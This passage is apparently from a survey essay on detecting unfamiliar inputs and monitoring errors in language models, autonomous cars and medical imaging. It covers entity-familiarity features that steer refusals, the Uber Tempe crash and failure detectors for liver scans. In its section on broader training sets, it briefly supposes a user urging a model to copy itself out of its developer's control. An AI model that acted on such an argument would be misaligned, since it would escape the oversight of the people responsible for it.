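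The errors grew faster than this account alone would explain. After training on chains of three, the model got 99.3% of such chains right. If each step were equally reliable in longer chains, it would get about 98% of chains of nine right, but it got only 79%. At each step the model also writes out the operations that remain, and it had never seen such a long list in training, so the individual steps may have been unfamiliar too. Writing out the list still helped, as average accuracy on chains of seven fell from 85% to 68% without it.

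*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also reports that a model trained on problems needing at most four steps succeeded on longer chains, and stresses that this depends on the right training data. Before training on short chains, Qwen3-4B had trained on a large body of text that might have included similar exercises. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, who knew everything their small models had seen, Liang and colleagues had no complete record of what Qwen3-4B had seen.

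None of these experiments tested whether a model can recognise that a problem is new. Zhao and colleagues observed that their models sometimes wrote fluent steps that didn't make logical sense, so fluent output isn't evidence that a problem is familiar.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some language models represent whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they analysed the models' features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a list of features as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

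For each direction, they calculated how much more often it was active for unknown entities than for known ones. They did this separately for the four kinds of entity and chose the direction whose smallest difference was largest, so it had to work for songs as well as for athletes. They chose a second direction in the same way, this time one more often active for known entities. "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine" activate the "known" direction, while "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" activate the "unknown" one. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" direction was active more often and the "known" direction less often.

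These directions also affect what the models do. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost every question, even about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

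Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features pushes the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this default, and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

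This resembles Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis for image classifiers, because in both cases the new input stands out by failing to activate familiar features. It can also go wrong in a similar way. If Claude recognises a person's name but knows nothing else about them, the familiar name can suppress the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

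A model can also treat something as familiar and still be wrong about it. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic. Changing the familiarity features still affected the answer, although the underlying knowledge was wrong.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve newer models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3, on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier that read a model's features at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, could tell real names from invented ones in every model family. Like Garrepalli's oracle, the classifier had learned from labelled examples of both kinds, so its success shows that the information is present in the features, but not that the model uses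 it.

For models with extra training on Polish text, the classifier's score also rose with a name's popularity, measured by visits to its Polish Wikipedia page. The rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 on average in the two Polish-adapted families, and at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Brzezinka compared two models before and after their Polish training, and the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is good evidence that such scores partly reflect what was in the training data.

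A model can represent unfamiliarity without acting on it. Qwen3-14B's features separated invented names from real ones, but the model answered every question confidently and was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of names. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the twelve models that refused to answer on its own. By adjusting a single direction in its features, Brzezinka raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered them from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found that some models often refuse to describe a person they don't recognise, while others always produce a confident biography.

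These models retain useful evidence that a prompt is unfamiliar, unlike an image classifier that has discarded what makes a dog different from a cat. Their failures often come from not using that evidence to refuse. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such evidence, because both studies used labelled negative examples. But the research mostly concerns names, and a prompt that combines well-known people, places and ideas in an entirely new way would probably activate the same "known" features as an ordinary one.

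### Broader training sets

Many developers respond to unfamiliar inputs by training on more kinds of them. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes this for decisions that matter a lot but rarely come up in ordinary chats. For instance, a user might argue that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. It also recommends varying details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting and length of a conversation. Even a small proportion of such examples might be enough to break up large regions of the input space that have no training examples into smaller gaps surrounded by them.

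Some of the experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues' models needed very few examples of a new combination. In Liang and colleagues' tests, adding some chains of five raised accuracy on chains of nine from 79% to 90% without increasing the number of training steps.

The opposing view is that broader training only moves the boundary. According to Goedecke, Zhao and colleagues' extra training fixes only the particular pattern it covers. The flat scores on a related benchmark in Spiesberger and colleagues' study suggest the same, and no feasible amount of extra text would cover a noticeable share of $10^{50}$ strings. *Broadening the training set for alignment* also acknowledges a risk specific to models that reason about their goals. If new examples teach a conclusion that conflicts with the rest of the training, a capable model might reason its way to rejecting it.

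The two views are compatible because one concerns how often users send unfamiliar prompts and the other concerns how many are possible. Broader training can make unfamiliar prompts rare in practice while still covering almost none of the input space. As these prompts become rarer, a detector's alarms become less useful because a larger share of them are false. In the earlier example with 1 OOD input in 100, 83% of the alarms were false. With the same detector and 1 unfamiliar prompt in 10,000, the share would be 99.8%.

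### New results in mathematics

Language models can help solve unfamiliar problems correctly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The training data must have contained the conjecture many times, but not a proof, because nobody had one. In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), so the model could not have got the result by repeating the prevailing view.

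Copying can't explain these proofs, even if their individual steps closely resemble known mathematics. The same is true of Liang and colleagues' long chains, though for the proofs, nobody told the model which operations to apply.

Novelty doesn't guarantee success either. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), and it solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about one in eleven (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). A detector that flagged every problem without a known solution would have flagged the successes along with the failures. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, but no such checker exists for a question about an obscure athlete. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it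 as correct without needing to measure how new it was (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

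## Reports from perception systems in use

Nothing like Lean can check whether a moving car has correctly identified the object in front of it, and no benchmark designer has chosen that object in advance. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's own data.

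### The Tempe crash

The car had radar, cameras and a lidar (a laser sensor). Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown), then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no assumed destination, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

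| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
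| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

By the last row, avoiding her required harder braking than the software allowed. The software was designed to wait one second before any braking in such emergencies, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down at a phone, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

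This was only partly a failure to recognise something unfamiliar. The software labelled the object "other" 5.2 seconds before the impact and returned to that label several times. Its repeated switching between labels was also a sign that it couldn't classify the object. But after each switch it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane.

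When the "other" label first appeared, the car was about 100 metres away. Steady braking at a little over 2 m/s², about a third of the maximum the software allowed, would have stopped it in time. However, the woman was not yet in the car's lane, and a car that braked for every unidentified object near the road would be hard to use. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about stopping for every object a sensor detects. Judging a rule of braking for every "other" label would require knowing how often the label appeared on ordinary drives.

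Other design decisions also mattered. Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase. At the permitted 5 m/s³, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. It had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

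The woman may not have been an OOD input. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The sensors had probably recorded many such people, but the designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. A person pushing a bicycle is an unusual combination of two familiar classes. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish familiar objects in unusual situations, such as an overturned truck, from objects of an unknown class.

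Two simulations suggest that a different system could have avoided the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own automatic braking switched on and ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through software from six months later, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking in time. But according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, that version kept each object's history, allowed for jaywalking, dropped the pause and included other changes. The replay therefore can't show which change made the difference. Neither simulation tested a separate novelty detector, so its effect on the crash is unknown.

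### Monitoring errors instead of novelty

In Tempe, a wrong prediction was dangerous whether or not the input was new. Guérin and colleagues argue that a *runtime monitor*, a component that rejects unsafe outputs while a system is running, should therefore catch the model's errors and not OOD inputs as such. The two goals differ in two of the four possible cases. Here they are for a classifier of cats and dogs, if a very bright photograph counts as OOD:

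| Input | Model's answer | Perfect OOD monitor | Perfect error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a cat (ID) | Cat (right) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ordinary photo of a cat (ID) | Dog (wrong) | Accepts | Rejects |
| Very bright photo of a cat (OOD) | Cat (right) | Rejects | Accepts |
| Photo of a frog (OOD) | Dog (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects |

To find out how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD monitor for two networks and 27 OOD test sets by giving it the true ID and OOD labels. In most experiments with OOD images from new classes, the monitor missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar images. With corrupted images and deliberate attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and rejected many correct answers.

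The 7% depends on how common OOD inputs are in the test. When new classes are rare, most of the errors a monitor needs to catch are on familiar inputs. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar images, and 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes. The model then makes 495 errors on familiar images and 100 on new classes, so a perfect OOD monitor catches only 17% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently for detecting errors than for detecting OOD inputs. The monitors need not change much, since researchers use the same scores for both purposes. But leaving misclassified training images out of a simple monitor's reference data raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with no noticeable loss of precision.

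The main difficulty with this approach is that someone has to know which answers are wrong. That is easy with a labelled benchmark, as Guérin and colleagues point out, but nobody has the correct label when a new input reaches a system in use. A test set also cannot include errors on kinds of input that nobody has thought to collect. A novelty alarm is still useful because it warns that the accuracy measured in testing may not apply, even if the answer is right.

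Knowing why an input is unfamiliar can help a system choose a response. Ferreira and colleagues agree that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch, but they treat inputs from new classes as a separate threat. If a camera image is noisy, the system may be able to clean it up or switch to a backup sensor. If a dog runs into the road and the model has no class for dogs, a sharper image won't produce a correct label, so the system needs a response that doesn't depend on the model labelling the dog correctly.

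### A field study of liver scans

Some researchers have tested monitors on routine medical data by having experts check the model's answers. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied a model that a Texas cancer centre was already using to outline the liver in CT scans. They tested six detectors on scans from 400 patients in the centre's internal database and 100 in its external one, which covered 69 sites in seven countries. Three readers rated each outline, and it counted as a failure if a majority judged that it needed major editing. There were 13 failures in the internal set (3%) and 5 in the external set (5%).

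The deployed model consists of five networks trained on different parts of the data. The new detector, Pairwise Surface DSC, compares the networks' outlines of the liver two at a time and measures how much of the surface agrees to within 2 millimetres. It flags a scan if the average agreement is below 99.67%. The table shows five of the six detectors. Its false-alarm counts are calculated from the published rates and are accurate to within a few scans.

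| Detector | Internal failures caught (of 13) | Internal false alarms (of 387) | External failures caught (of 5) | External false alarms (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 | 77 | 2 | 46 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 0 | 38 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 143 | 5 | 44 |
| Pairwise overlap of outlines | 11 | 90 | 5 | 23 |
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 13 | 46 | 5 | 22 |

The output-based scores did badly, as they often do on benchmarks. Disagreement between networks worked much better here than in the earlier image tests, where it was unreliable, perhaps because differences between outlines closely resemble the errors clinicians have to correct. Even with the best detector, 46 of 59 internal alarms were false. But a reader who checked only those 59 scans would have found every failure without looking at the other 341.

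The perfect catch rate is less certain than it looks. A detector that catches only 80% of failures would still catch all 13 about one time in eighteen, and one that catches 55% would catch all five about one time in twenty. Bennett and colleagues' confidence intervals, from 1.00 to 1.00, don't reflect this uncertainty because they come from resampling the same scans. If the original sample has no missed failures, no resample can have one.

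The study doesn't give a rate of OOD inputs, because it classified outlines as successes or failures and didn't classify scans as ID or OOD. The external scans came from a wider range of scanners and typically had thinner slices, but the average quality of the outlines was practically the same. The best detector's false-alarm rate still rose from 12% to 23%, so the detector may have responded partly to differences that didn't make the outlines worse, as one would expect from Guérin and colleagues' argument.

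The data were also less varied than the full range of scans a hospital receives. The internal database search returned 17,911 scans. Bennett and colleagues kept 1,890 of these, then sampled one per patient. They kept only scans described as showing the liver, and excluded those that were unsuitable for diagnosis or showed only part of the liver. These criteria make sense for testing liver outlines, but they probably removed many of the strangest inputs.

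Setting the thresholds took another 400 scans, 52 of which a radiologist had marked as failures. Conformal methods can limit false alarms using only successful cases, but estimating how many failures a detector misses requires examples of failure. These are scarce when a model works well, and Bennett and colleagues note that users may have to collect new ones whenever the model changes. The failure rate also depends on who judges the scans. The radiologist who marked 13% of the threshold scans as failures would have failed 10% of the internal test scans, but the majority vote failed only 3%.

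### Responses to alarms

The liver study was retrospective, so no clinician acted on its warnings. *CHILD* (2026) proposes a detector for clinics that can ask physicians to review a limited share of incoming cases, but its experiments use benchmark labels in place of physicians' answers. Neither study can show whether a busy doctor would check the flagged cases carefully or start to dismiss them after many false alarms.

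A request for human help can fail if the human answers wrongly. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car that came upon a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arms out in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. A better detector wouldn't have helped, because the car had already stopped and sent the right question.

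False alarms also matter when the response is slower. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) studies rain gauges in African and American weather networks. A gauge blocked by dust reports zero rain, which is also the most common correct reading, so no single reading looks unusual. The detectors therefore compare each gauge with its neighbours over several days. Waiting longer reduces false alarms and wasted visits by technicians, but more data are lost if the gauge really is blocked. The existing methods also performed poorly when a whole cluster of gauges failed together, as might happen in a dust storm, because the faulty gauges gave matching readings. These comparisons used simulated blockages, so they measure delay and false alarms but not how technicians responded.

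Tematelewo also argues that vision systems need to identify the kind of novelty before responding, since most detectors handle only one kind. The test system in the thesis detects a novelty in wildlife photographs, identifies its type and then applies a strategy for that type. The software in Tempe had a label for unknown objects, but its strategy for them was to assume that they would not move.

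### The missing denominator

Investigators usually learn of a failure because it led to a crash or other incident, so it is hard to say how often failures happen. Uber's records for the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one, the test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane. Such a list leaves out misidentifications that had no consequences, and those may be the majority.

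Investigators face the same problem with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). It relies on cameras, and separate software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, examines nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine, which does not mean it would have prevented them.

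Dividing nine crashes by the roughly 2.4 million vehicles that have the system wouldn't give a reliable crash rate. Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting, and the number of vehicles doesn't show how far they drove in glare or fog. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA says drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. It asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, and for the number and timing of visibility alerts on drives that ended in a crash. NHTSA could use the mileage to estimate a rough crash rate. To work out how often the alerts are false or missing, it would also need records of uneventful drives through glare and fog.
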